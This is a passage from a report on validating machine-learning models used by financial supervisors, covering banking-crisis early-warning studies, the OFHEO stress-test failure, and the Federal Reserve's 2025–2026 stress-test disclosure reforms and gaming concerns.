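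The tree model missed six crises: Sweden in 1878, the United Kingdom in 1890 and 1974, Spain in 1977, the United States in 1984 and Japan in 1997. Bluwstein and colleagues offer a reason for each. They attribute Britain's 1890 crisis to one bank's exposure to Argentina, which would hardly show in national totals. For Japan, some databases date the crisis to 1992, and the model gave warnings in the late 1980s. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers looked for them only after they knew which crises the model had missed.

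The scores also depended heavily on how the team assigned rows to folds. The extremely randomised trees had an AUROC of 0.91 when the team assigned each row at random and 0.87 in the main test. Their AUROC fell to 0.77 when the team kept all countries' rows for the same year together, as well as the rows for the same crisis. Most of this drop came from 2008. Rapid global credit growth was a much more important warning sign then than before earlier crises, and a model that had not seen the build-up to 2008 could not learn this. The trees still had an AUROC at least 0.04 higher than logistic regression in all four versions of the test.

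The team also found a leak in its global features. A model can infer the year from an average over all countries, as it can from the oil price in the earlier example. The researchers shuffled the yearly averages so that they contained no economic information, and a model with one shuffled feature had an AUROC of 0.82, as high as logistic regression with all 12 real features. The team fixed the leak by leaving each country out of its own global average. With the corrected features, a model using only global credit growth scored 0.58, and one using only the global yield curve scored 0.62.

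### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Bluwstein and colleagues also ran a forecasting test, in which the models learned only from earlier years, as in the Bundesbank study. The AUROCs were:

| Method | 1946–2016 | 1946–2003 | 2004–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
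| Support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. From 2004 to 2016, which includes the whole Bundesbank test period, the extremely randomised trees scored 0.870 and logistic regression scored 0.867. All the scores are probably slightly too high, because the team tried two ways of balancing crisis and calm years in the training data and reported the better result for each method.

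So machine learning's clear lead at the Bank of England appears only in cross-validation. But the choice of test does not explain why the Bundesbank's random forest did so badly. Over a similar period, and also in a forecasting test, the Bank of England's random forest had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.52 at the Bundesbank. Several other differences could have contributed:

| | Beutel and colleagues | Bluwstein and colleagues |
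|---|---|---|
| Data begin | 1970s for most countries | 1870 |
| Crises in the data | 22 | 49 |
| Rows per crisis | Up to eight quarters | Up to two years |
| Yield curve and global credit | Not included | Included |
| Random forest settings | Tuned by cross-validation | Software defaults |

The amount of history probably matters most. The Bank of England's models had been trained on more than twice as many crises by the time they reached 2008. One of the team's checks supports this. Separate figures for household and business loans are mostly available only after 1945, and the rows that have them include 52 pre-crisis years instead of 95. When the team retrained its standard models on those rows alone, the extremely randomised trees, the random forest and logistic regression all scored 0.83, even in cross-validation. Part of the trees' advantage may therefore come from the older data, either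 because it gives the models more to learn from or because a flexible model can learn different rules for different eras, while logistic regression has to use the same weights for 1890 and 1990.

The random forest's settings may also have hurt its performance in the Bundesbank study. A forest works best when its trees differ from one another, so the algorithm normally considers only a few features for each question. The Bundesbank's tuning set this number to nine of the ten features, so the trees were probably very similar. A forest that resamples single quarters also treats the eight similar quarters before each crisis as separate evidence. Beutel and colleagues suspected that links between the rows made it hard to grow sufficiently different trees.

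Researchers could test these explanations by changing one difference at a time, for instance by running the Bundesbank's methods on the Bank of England's data. The Bundesbank team published its programs in *Codes for Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (JFS, 2019)* but said that some of the data were proprietary and could not be shared. In 2023, Bluwstein and colleagues released *Replication Material for "Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction"*, a package with a description of both code and data.

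Until someone does this, neither study gives supervisors good evidence that machine learning forecasts country crises better than logistic regression. The methods forecast about equally well when given a long history and suitable features, but the flexible ones sometimes did much worse with a shorter history.

### Other studies of countries

Bluwstein and colleagues cite several other studies that favour machine learning. One used boosted trees on data from 100 countries between 1970 and 2017, and another found that recurrent neural networks, which process data as a sequence, did better than ordinary neural networks and logistic regression. The Bundesbank team points out a weakness in one of the best-known studies, by Alessi and Detken (2018). Its random forest had an AUROC of 0.94 in cross-validation, only 0.01 above the better of two versions of logistic regression (0.93 and 0.84), and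 cross-validation tends to favour flexible models.

Fouliard, Howell and Rey, in *Answering the Queen*, avoid having to choose one method. They combine the forecasts of many models, which they call experts, and give more weight to those that have done well so far. In a simple version of this approach, the weight of expert *i* at time *t* is

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{i,t}}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{j,t}}}$$

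where *L* is the expert's total past error and *η* sets how quickly the weights react. If two experts have total errors of 2 and 3 and *η* is 1, they get weights of 73% and 27%. The experts include both regressions and decision trees, and the data cover seven countries from 1985 to 2018. Fouliard and colleagues report that the combination predicted systemic crises 12 quarters ahead with few false signals in most cases.

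This approach suits a supervisor that does not know which model to trust, but the weights can adjust to only a handful of crises in seven countries over three decades. They also adjust late, because nobody can score a forecast made 12 quarters ahead until three years have passed.

The IMF uses machine-learning models in its vulnerability exercise, which regularly assesses near-term economic risks in all its member countries. *How to Assess Country Risk* (2021) describes these models, which the IMF compared with conventional ones before adopting them. The exercise covers several kinds of crisis, so success in predicting a sudden loss of foreign funding, for example, would be weak evidence that the models predict banking crises well.

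### Individual banks

Individual banks fail more often than banking systems, so flexible models have more examples of distress to learn from. In *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, Suss and Treitel (2019) used confidential returns that British banks filed with their supervisors from 2006 to 2012, and measured distress by the supervisors' assessments of each bank's riskiness. The random forest did significantly better than the other methods on both AUROC and the Brier score, and it still did better when they varied the relative weight given to missed cases and false alarms.

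These data come from a single financial crisis and its aftermath, so no way of splitting them could show how well the forest would predict distress in a different kind of crisis. The choice of outcome also limits what the result means, because a model trained on supervisors' assessments learns to predict what supervisors will think. That could help them notice a problem sooner, but the model may also learn to miss the problems they miss.

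Petropoulos, Siakoulis and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting bank insolvencies using machine learning techniques*, studied failures of American banks. Their random forest performed best both on unseen banks and on a later period, where neural networks did almost as well. Measures of earnings and capital contributed most to the predictions. Testing on a later period provides stronger evidence than cross-validation, but most of the hundreds of American banks that failed after 2008 had made bad loans, especially on property. A model trained on the early failures could therefore recognise the later ones by the same signs.

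The longest record comes from *Failing Banks* (2024), for which Correia, Luck and Verner, two of them Federal Reserve economists, assembled data on American banks from 1863 to 2024, including more than 5,000 failures. Failing banks typically had growing losses, falling capital and increasing dependence on expensive funding. The researchers conclude that a few figures from published accounts make failures highly predictable. A supervisor should therefore compare any complex model with a regression on those figures, because outperforming a poorly chosen regression would prove little.

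### A small case from Nigeria

A high score can mean little when the test is very small, as a recent preprint shows. *Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System For Banking Crises* (2026) uses 60 rows of annual data on Nigeria from 1954 to 2014, including 11 crisis years. The researchers describe a sensible design in which they trained four models on the years up to 2000, tested them on 2001 to 2014, and created artificial crisis cases only in the training data. XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, had an AUROC of 1.0 and an accuracy of 92%.

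The preprint does not state how many crisis years were in the test, but the scores reveal it. XGBoost found every crisis year, and two thirds of its alarms were right. The four models' accuracies (92%, 83%, 83% and 75%) fit 12 test years, not the 14 from 2001 to 2014. The only combination that matches all the figures is two crisis years and ten calm ones:

| Model | Crisis years flagged (of 2) | Calm years flagged (of 10) | Reported AUROC |
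|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |

XGBoost outperformed logistic regression by classifying one more calm year correctly. The random forest did worse than logistic regression, although the preprint concludes that tree-based models did better. With only two crisis years, the 95% interval for a perfect hit rate runs from 34% to 100%. The support vector machine flagged both crisis years and only two of the ten calm ones. If those alarms came from the same scores as its AUROC, the AUROC must be at least 0.8. The reported value is lower, so the ranking was probably reversed by mistake.

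The test may not have been out of time. The introduction dates Nigeria's latest crisis to 2009–2014, which would put six crisis years in the test period. A random 20% test set that kept the share of crisis years constant would contain exactly 12 years, two of them crisis years. A reviewer would have to see the code to find out how the data were split.

The preprint also reports a cross-validation AUROC of 0.995 for the random forest on the training data. The researchers added the artificial crisis cases before cross-validating, so this score is affected by the oversampling leak described earlier, although they kept those cases out of the final test set.

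Even with a clean test, the model would not give an early warning. It predicts whether a year is a crisis year, and the predicted risk rises mainly in the crisis year itself. One of its features is a flag for systemic crises, which is on in 10 of the 60 years. If those 10 are among the 11 years of banking crisis, the flag alone would identify all but one of the crisis years. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, including the small test and the lack of advance warning. They describe the model as a tool for tracking crises and say it is not ready for use in policy.

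### Warnings made before the event

All the tests described so far were run by people who already knew what happened in 2008. An authority can avoid this hindsight by logging each forecast with its date, the model version, the alarm threshold and the forecast horizon, then comparing it with what happens.

Live records are especially important for language models, because only forecasts of events after a model's training data ends provide a fair test. If a supervisor asks a model to judge a bank from its 2006 accounts, the model's training data probably covers what happened to the bank in 2008. Removing the bank's name may not help if the model can identify the bank from its figures.

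Economists at the BIS have published live warnings based on simple indicators rather than machine learning. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018), Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann compared credit gaps and debt burdens with fixed thresholds and found that Canada, China and Hong Kong stood out. Canada and Hong Kong had no systemic banking crisis in the following three years. In China, the authorities took over a failing regional bank in 2019, but the banking system kept working. Three warnings are too few to judge the indicators, because an indicator that is right about one time in four will often be wrong three times in a row.

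No comparable public log seems to exist for a supervisor's machine-learning model. Authorities that use such models may well keep one internally, and the IMF's regular exercise should have produced years of dated assessments by now.

The failures of March 2023 would have been a good test of early-warning models, because Silicon Valley Bank differed from most of the banks that failed after 2008. It had few bad loans, but it had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose during 2022. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so depositors had good reason to run. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) compared it with other American banks shortly after it failed. About one bank in ten had larger unrecognised losses, and a similar share had less capital, but only about one in a hundred depended more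 on uninsured deposits.

The bank stood out for its combination of losses and uninsured deposits, a kind of pattern that a random forest can find and a plain logistic regression misses. However, the forest would have needed past examples to learn from, and few banks had failed this way in the preceding decades. It would also have needed the market value of the bonds as a feature, because the bank's reported capital did not reflect most of the losses. An economist who understood the mechanism could have added the losses, the uninsured deposits and their interaction to a logistic regression by hand.

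The forecast horizon would have been another problem. The bonds had lost little value by the end of 2021, so the data available to a model that predicted failures more than a year ahead would have shown hardly any of the losses. The losses were visible in the notes to the accounts by the end of 2022, but the bank failed only about ten weeks later. To catch such cases, a supervisor needs to update its data often and estimate how a rise in interest rates would affect each bank, which is closer to a stress test than to an early-warning model.

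### Whether crises are too rare for AI

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that AI is least reliable for the events that matter most, systemic crises. They contrast these with routine tasks such as detecting fraud, where data are plentiful, the rules rarely change and mistakes do little harm. AI loses its advantage as events become rarer and rules change more often.

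Danielsson and Uthemann argue that systemic crises are rare, with a typical rich country spending one year in 43 in one, and that each is unique in its details. Excessive borrowing, a rush to safe assets and a lack of transparency are common to all crises, but supervisors have to regulate specific products and institutions. In 2008 the problem lay in complex securities built from risky American mortgages, and Danielsson and Uthemann think it was practically impossible to know beforehand to watch data on these securities. They add that supervisors would have prevented the crisis if they had foreseen its details.

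The financial system also reacts to supervision. Economists once saw a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment in past data, but when governments tried to use it, people changed how they set wages and prices, and the pattern broke down. Similarly, if a supervisor acts on a model's warnings about one kind of lending, banks may move the risk to areas the model does not cover. A new rule can also make old data a poor guide to how banks will behave.

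An early-warning model looks for common weaknesses, which Danielsson and Uthemann agree are present in every crisis, so it does not have to predict the details of the next one. Bluwstein and colleagues likewise describe credit growth and the yield curve as signs that a country is vulnerable, not as triggers of a crisis. In the Bundesbank test, a logistic regression that had no information on mortgage securities flagged three in four pre-crisis quarters, nearly all of them before the 2008 crisis. A supervisor could have used such a warning to demand more capital without knowing which product would fail.

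Combining data from many countries also increases the number of crises in the dataset. If each country averaged one crisis year in 43, 17 countries together would have about four crisis years per decade. But crises often strike many countries at once, so the number of independent examples grows more slowly than the number of countries.

Supervisors may have foreseen some crises but lacked the power or the will to prevent them, so a crisis alone does not show that they missed the risk. Like models, people who rely on judgement have few crises to learn from, so a model's record should be compared with theirs and not with perfect foresight.

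The test results partly support both sides. The trees' AUROC of 0.77 in Bluwstein and colleagues' strictest cross-validation suggests that new crises can be predicted, but less accurately than familiar ones. Beutel and colleagues also reversed their test, fitting logistic regression to data from mid-2005 onwards and using it to predict earlier crises. It flagged 72 of 111 pre-crisis quarters but also 514 of 1,368 calm ones, with an AUROC of 0.68. A model trained mainly on the 2008 crisis predicts the crises of the 1970s and 1990s poorly, and it may predict the next one just as poorly.

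Even a model that used the true probabilities would miss some crises, and a simple model may predict nearly as well. Beutel and colleagues cite Boissay, Collard and Smets (2016), who simulated an economy in which credit booms cause crises. The true model missed about a third of the crises, and a logistic regression fitted to the simulated data did almost as well, so a more complex method could have gained little.

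The reply therefore supports early-warning models in general better than it supports machine learning. The number of past crises has hardly changed since Danielsson and Uthemann wrote, although AI systems have become much more capable. A flexible model of country crises still has a few dozen events at most from which to learn its extra detail. Machine learning has a better chance with individual banks, at least until they start failing in a new way, because it can learn from hundreds or thousands of past failures.

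## Validating stress-test models

The tests in the previous section compared forecasts with what later happened to countries and banks. A stress-test model rarely allows this comparison, because its scenario is hypothetical.

Severe recessions are also rare. Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor and former vice chair for supervision, explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that unemployment normally has to peak at 10% or more in the scenarios the Federal Reserve runs through its own models. US unemployment has reached 10% in only three periods since 1948. In the most recent, 2020, it rose to almost 15%, but banks' loan losses stayed low, largely because the government supported household incomes and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. A model that projected heavy losses at 15% unemployment would have been wrong about 2020 but might be right about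 a recession without such support.

### Beyond the range of past data

Suppose a supervisor trains a model of loan losses on years in which unemployment never passed 8%, and banks lost 4% of their loans when it was near that level. The stress scenario has 10% unemployment. A decision tree groups the scenario with the quarters near 8%, so it predicts their average loss of 4%. It would predict the same at 20% unemployment. A linear regression that adds half a point of losses for each point of unemployment predicts 5% for the stress scenario.

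For a bank with 100 billion of loans and 100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the two projections differ by 1 billion, or one percentage point of the capital ratio. The data cannot show which is more accurate, because they contain no case with unemployment above 8%. The regression at least projects higher losses in a worse recession, but the linear relationship it uses is an assumption. If house prices fall so far that many borrowers owe more than their homes are worth, losses could reach 7%.

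Random forests and boosted trees have the same problem as a single tree, since an average or sum of flat predictions is also flat. A supervisor who made the scenario harsher might see no change in the results and mistakenly conclude that the bank could withstand the harsher conditions. A neural network's predictions may level off or continue in a straight line, depending on its activation functions. In either case, its predictions at 10% unemployment depend on how training happened to shape it near 8%.

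A scenario can also be unfamiliar when every variable is within its past range. American recessions have typically brought lower interest rates, so a scenario that combines high unemployment with high interest rates has few precedents. This is why the Prudential Regulation Authority's definition of a bank model's operating boundaries includes how the variables moved together. One way to measure how unusual a combination is, for a bank's model or a supervisor's own, is the Mahalanobis distance:

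$$D=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here *x* is the scenario, *μ* contains the variables' past averages, and Σ describes how much they varied and how closely they moved together. Suppose unemployment and interest rates had a correlation of −0.8. A scenario with unemployment two standard deviations above average and interest rates two below has a distance of 2.1. If both are two standard deviations above average, the distance is 6.3. The team can compare a scenario's distance with the largest in the training data. If it is far larger, the model's projection may still be right, but past data provide little support for it.

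### Substitutes for an outcome test

The closest substitute for observing losses in a stress scenario is a back-test on a past recession. For example, the team leaves out all banks' data from 2007 to 2010, fits the model to the other years, feeds in unemployment and house prices from the recession, and compares projected losses with actual ones. This tests extrapolation, because the model has to project losses in worse conditions than any it was trained on. But most datasets contain only one or two severe recessions, and the people who chose the model's variables already knew what happened in 2008. The final model will also differ from the tested one, since the team will want to include the recession in its training data.

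A supervisor can also check old stress tests by feeding in the economy that followed. Let *L* be the bank's actual losses, *f* the model, *x*ₛ the scenario and *x*ᵣ the economy as it turned out. The gap between actual and projected losses then has two parts:

$$L-f(x_s)=\big[L-f(x_r)\big]+\big[f(x_r)-f(x_s)\big]$$

A stress test's projected losses can differ from actual losses because the model is wrong or because the scenario differed from what happened. Suppose a stress test projected losses of 5 billion and the bank lost 3 billion. If the model projects only 2 billion when the team reruns it with the economic conditions that actually occurred, it underestimated losses by 1 billion. The harsh scenario hid this error and made the model look cautious.

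*Backtesting European Stress Tests* (Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, 2017) applied this idea to banks in the European Union. It used the banks' projections in different scenarios to estimate how strongly each bank's losses responded to the economy, and then predicted losses from the economic conditions that followed. The stress tests were informative and unbiased on average, though they seemed to underestimate how exposed banks were in countries with weaker banking systems. These results concern bank models, which supervisors had challenged. They also mostly describe performance in ordinary conditions, because the real economy is usually much milder than the scenario. A bank may also change its lending after the test, and then even a perfect model would miss some losses unless the team added the new loans to its inputs.

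Sensitivity analysis requires no observed outcomes, because the team changes one input at a time and sees how the projection responds. Raising unemployment from 8% to 10% increases projected losses by a point in the regression but doesn't change them in the tree, so this check would reveal the tree's problem within minutes.

The team can vary the model's estimates as well. Suppose unemployment averaged 5.5% in the training data and the regression's slope of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.15. At unemployment *u*, the uncertainty about the slope alone gives the projection a margin of

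$$\pm\,1.96\times 0.15\times(u-5.5)$$

The margin is 0.7 points at 8% unemployment and 1.3 points at 10%, so the projected loss of 5% could be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.3%. For the bank in the example, that is more than a percentage point of capital in each direction. The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation assumes that losses rise with unemployment in a straight line.

A challenger model tests how much a stress-test projection depends on the choice of method. If two models fit the past equally well but their projections for the scenario differ by a percentage point, the difference comes from the method, and the historical data do not show which projection is right. Agreement is less informative, because both models were fitted to the same history and may share the same mistake.

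The team can also restrict the shape of the model's response. The monotonic rule described earlier, which would stop projected losses from falling as unemployment rises, does not help here because a flat line obeys it. A better option is to fit a linear regression first and train a tree *T* only on the errors it leaves:

$$\hat y = a + b\,u + T(x)$$

At 10% unemployment, the linear part of the model keeps rising, while the tree's correction stays at its last value. An authority could instead set a minimum slope based on expert judgement. These restrictions are assumptions about severe recessions, so a reviewer should see the results with and without them.

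Finally, an authority can use losses from a place that has suffered a worse recession. The US supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did this in the 1990s, but its stress test still failed.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy and guarantee American mortgages. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion in mortgages. A 1992 law created their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), by three Federal Reserve economists, examines what went wrong.

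The law required the test to reflect the worst losses that any sizeable region had suffered. OFHEO chose mortgages made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and adjusted its model to produce comparable losses. The companies needed enough capital to survive ten years of such conditions, plus a margin of 30%. After the test took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero". Both companies exceeded the requirement in all 24 quarters it applied. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion.

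OFHEO had published its equations, so Frame and colleagues could rebuild the model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. Defaults during the crisis were four to five times as high as the model predicted. OFHEO had estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimates or added variables, although lenders had changed their standards considerably.

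When the researchers re-estimated the same model every quarter, predicted defaults rose substantially from 2005. An updated copy of its own model would therefore have been a useful challenger for OFHEO, giving it about three years' warning before the companies failed. Adding borrowers' credit scores and how well they had documented their loan applications improved the forecasts further.

The scenario was also too mild. House prices in it fell by 11% from peak to trough, compared with 18% in reality, and they rose for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. By changing the model and the scenario separately, the researchers could see how much each contributed:

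| Model | House prices | When the test would have found too little capital |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's scenario | Not before the companies failed |
| Updated quarterly, with more variables | OFHEO's scenario | About mid-2007 |
| Updated quarterly, with more variables | Actual prices after 2006 | End of 2006 |

The last row uses house prices that nobody knew in 2006, so it helps explain the failure but is not a test OFHEO could have run. The choice of variables added in the second row also reflects some hindsight, although published research had already linked those variables to defaults.

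Even the best model in the table would have missed part of the problem, because OFHEO tested only the mortgages that the companies already had, and loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. In the 1990s, officials had debated including future loans, but decided that the benefits did not justify guessing how many loans the companies would buy and how risky those loans would be.

Frame and colleagues suggest that OFHEO left its model unchanged partly because the law required it to disclose the model in full, including the parameter estimates, so any material change would have meant a cumbersome administrative process. The Federal Reserve has now chosen to disclose its own models in similar detail.

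### The Federal Reserve's disclosure

The Federal Reserve's stress-test models are largely conventional regressions, combined with accounting formulas and calculations of what trading positions would be worth at the scenario's prices. None of the main models appears to be a random forest or a neural network. A person with enough time can read every equation, so machine learning contributes little to the difficulty of validating these models.

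Since 2020, each large bank's stress capital buffer has equalled the largest fall in its capital ratio that these models project, plus a year of planned dividends. The minimum buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Banking associations sued in December 2024, arguing that models with such consequences have the force of law and that the public must be able to comment on them. Until then, the Federal Reserve had described its methods each year but had not published everything needed to reproduce the results.

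In October 2025 the Federal Reserve released detailed documentation of its stress-test models, including equations, variables and coefficients, and proposed to do so every year. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) would also let the public comment on each year's scenarios, and on any material change to a model before its first use. According to a Federal Reserve staff memo (2025), the test would start from banks' accounts at the end of September instead of December to allow time for these comments.

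In a February 2026 letter, the Bank Policy Institute (2026) and five other associations welcomed most of this but asked for a chance to comment on every model change, not only the material ones. They opposed the September date because it would make the data a quarter older. In a footnote, they also asked for clearer data definitions, more precise coefficients, and "validation and back-testing artifacts".

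That last request is for evidence that the equations and precise coefficients don't provide. A bank can use them to reproduce its own projected losses, but it can't tell from them how far the model's past projections were from actual losses, or which alternatives the Federal Reserve tried and rejected.

In December 2025, the Federal Reserve published a further analysis that, according to its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025), compared the results of the 2025 stress test under the existing and proposed models. Like a test against a challenger model, this comparison shows how much the results depend on the choice of model, but not which set of models is more accurate.

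In a dissenting *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr wrote that the Federal Reserve's new stress-test models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its income model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely on estimates from the banking industry, which would then have a reason to be optimistic. Running the old and new models on actual economic conditions from the 2007 to 2009 recession would be a fairer way to choose between them than comparing how much capital each implies.

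Barr also objected that projected operational losses, such as those from fraud and lawsuits, would no longer depend on the scenario. A sensitivity analysis of that model would find no response to unemployment, as with the decision tree, but in this case by design. That would be a flaw if such losses rise in recessions, and past data can help show whether they do.

### What happened in 2026

On 4 February 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on the models, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). This avoided setting new requirements with models that were about to change. Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), arguing that the frozen buffers were out of date and should reflect banks'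 most recent risks. He added that the board had already made model changes that reduced the test's severity, but not others that would have kept it realistic.

The 2026 test did not affect banks' capital buffers. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020. Safer banks, a milder scenario or more lenient models could each explain the smaller fall. The Federal Reserve could separate these effects by running the 2025 models on the 2026 banks and scenario, then changing one element at a time, as the study of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did.

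The Federal Reserve Board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules closely follow the proposals. Bao, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. The Federal Reserve also asked for new comments on its model of non-interest income, such as fees, so that the model better reflects differences between banks' businesses.

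From 2028, the buffer of a bank tested two years in a row will depend on the average of its last two results. The delay ensures that the average includes only results from models that the public has had a chance to comment on. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to make buffers about 50% less volatile from year to year without materially changing overall requirements. Averaging could achieve this by itself. If *r*ₜ is the result in year *t*, the average changes by

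$$\frac{r_t+r_{t-1}}{2}-\frac{r_{t-1}+r_{t-2}}{2}=\frac{r_t-r_{t-2}}{2}$$

When yearly results vary independently, averaging two years of them typically halves the year-to-year change in the buffer. The buffer becomes steadier but no more accurate, because if the model underestimates losses, the average will too. The buffer also takes two years to fully reflect a real increase in risk.

The Federal Reserve does not appear to have released the validation results that the associations wanted. In early 2026, its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page listed documents on the scenarios, the models and the changes to them, but no validation report or back-test. The final rules let the public comment regularly on the models, but commenters will have to judge them largely without evidence of how well they have worked.

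### The dispute over gaming

Critics of disclosure argue that banks will use the published models to reduce their capital requirements without reducing their risks. Suppose the supervisor's model projects losses of 3% on one type of loan and 5% on another, while a bank estimates from its own data that both will lose 5%. By moving 10 billion from the second type to the first, the bank would cut its projected losses by 200 million but remain just as risky by its own estimate. A published decision tree would be even easier to exploit. If projected losses jumped when a loan exceeded 80% of a property's value, banks could avoid the jump by lending just under 80%.

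In an April 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters compared the reforms to letting banks choose the exam questions and then giving them the answers. Barr gives an example from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. These contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but renewing them in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive.

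This happened before the Federal Reserve published its coefficients, so banks could game the test without them. Supervisors eventually dealt with it, which gives some support to the reply, quoted by the risk managers' association GARP (2026), that supervisors can guard against gaming through regular examinations. But examiners will have more to look for now that banks can calculate the effect of each change in advance. According to Barr, the Federal Reserve's proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

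A back-test cannot measure this effect, because banks in 2008 had not seen the equations. An authority could instead monitor where banks grow after disclosure. The largest American banks also run stress tests with their own models, so the Federal Reserve could check whether they are expanding in the types of lending where it projects much lower losses than they do.

That check works only while banks' models remain independent. Barr warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks invest less in their own risk management and concentrate on predicting the Federal Reserve's results. The supervisor would then lose dozens of natural challenger models. Banks might also crowd into the assets for which the published models project the smallest losses, so a single modelling error could affect many banks at once.

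Barr's other main warning is that yearly consultation will make the models slow to change, and he gives Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as the example. The comparison is fair but not exact, because OFHEO never updated its model, whereas the Federal Reserve plans to revise its models regularly and has to consult only on material changes. The case also shows a benefit of disclosure, since outside researchers could measure how badly OFHEO's model had failed because they had its equations. In principle, someone could have done the same in 2006. Outsiders would find this harder with the Federal Reserve's models because the detailed loan data that banks submit are confidential.

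Banks have little reason to report errors that work in their favour, so if most comments come from them, repeated revisions could lower requirements even when each comment is correct. Publishing back-tests would help correct this, since anyone could see which losses the models had underestimated. It would also show banks where to take hidden risks, but they can already work out much of that from the coefficients.

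Barr would prefer that the Federal Reserve stop using the stress test to set capital requirements and raise fixed requirements to compensate. The Federal Reserve could then keep its models private, change them quickly and run several scenarios. An error in a model would also do less harm. But requirements would reflect each bank's risks less closely, though Barr would let the Federal Reserve's board set individual requirements in exceptional cases.

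### Machine learning in stress tests

The Cambridge survey described earlier suggests that few supervisors use machine learning for stress testing. Researchers have mostly used it to choose variables or allow for curved relationships. *Lasso Regressions and Forecasting Models in Applied Stress Testing* (Chan-Lau, 2017), an International Monetary Fund working paper, uses the lasso to model default rates by industry. The method suits stress testing because there may be as many candidate economic variables as quarters of data. The resulting model is still a linear regression, so its predictions respond to a worse scenario. However, the lasso may drop a variable that hardly moved in the past, even if it is central to the scenario.

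*The Validation of Machine-Learning Models for the Stress Testing of Credit Risk* (Jacobs, 2018) studied a more flexible method, multivariate adaptive regression splines, which joins straight lines with different slopes. In tests on American banks' regulatory filings, the method predicted losses on unseen data more accurately than a vector autoregression, a standard model in which several economic series depend on their own and each other's past values. Beyond the range of the data, a spline model normally continues along its last straight line, so its predictions don't stay flat as a tree's do. But the slope of that line may depend on a handful of quarters from a single recession.

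In *A false sense of security in applying handpicked equations for stress test purposes*, European Central Bank researchers Gross and Población (2015) argued that banks should combine many equations, weighted by how well each explains the data, instead of choosing one. This is Bayesian model averaging, a statistical method that some would not call machine learning. Averaging makes it harder for a bank to pick an equation that happens to give low losses, and the spread of the equations' results gives the supervisor a measure of uncertainty. However, all the equations are still estimated from the same historical data.

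There is less public evidence about the banks' own models. Banks apply these models to the common scenario in the European Union's stress test, so machine learning could enter the test through them. Intesa Sanpaolo already uses machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. But a model that ranks borrowers well today may not predict how many will default in a recession. A supervisor reviewing a bank that uses such a model should ask which equation links default rates to the scenario, and test that equation separately.

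In 2026 the European Central Bank also ran a reverse stress test, in which banks start from a severe outcome and look for events that could cause it. Most of the 110 banks covered could develop meaningful scenarios that reflected their own weaknesses, according to *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus* (2026), a summary by ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association. Reverse stress testing reduces dependence on a single scenario chosen by the authorities, but a bank still needs a model to connect events with losses. If the model's predicted losses level off outside the range of past data, as a decision tree's do, the bank could keep making the scenario more severe without ever reaching the outcome it started from.

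## Documentation, independent review and public evidence

A reviewer can find out within minutes that a model's projected losses level off, but only with the code, the data and a record of how the team built the model. Under the British rules, a bank's records should let an outside expert reproduce a model's results. A supervisor that held its own models to this standard would need thorough records on each one.

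### What a complete file holds

The example in the table continues the earlier one, an early-warning model that caught 16 of 20 distressed banks.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted uses | Ranks banks for inspection; staff may not use it to set capital requirements |
| Data and dates | Quarterly returns as first filed, extracted on 3 March 2025 |
| Outcome definition | Failure, state aid or forced merger within four quarters, with a dated list of the 20 cases |
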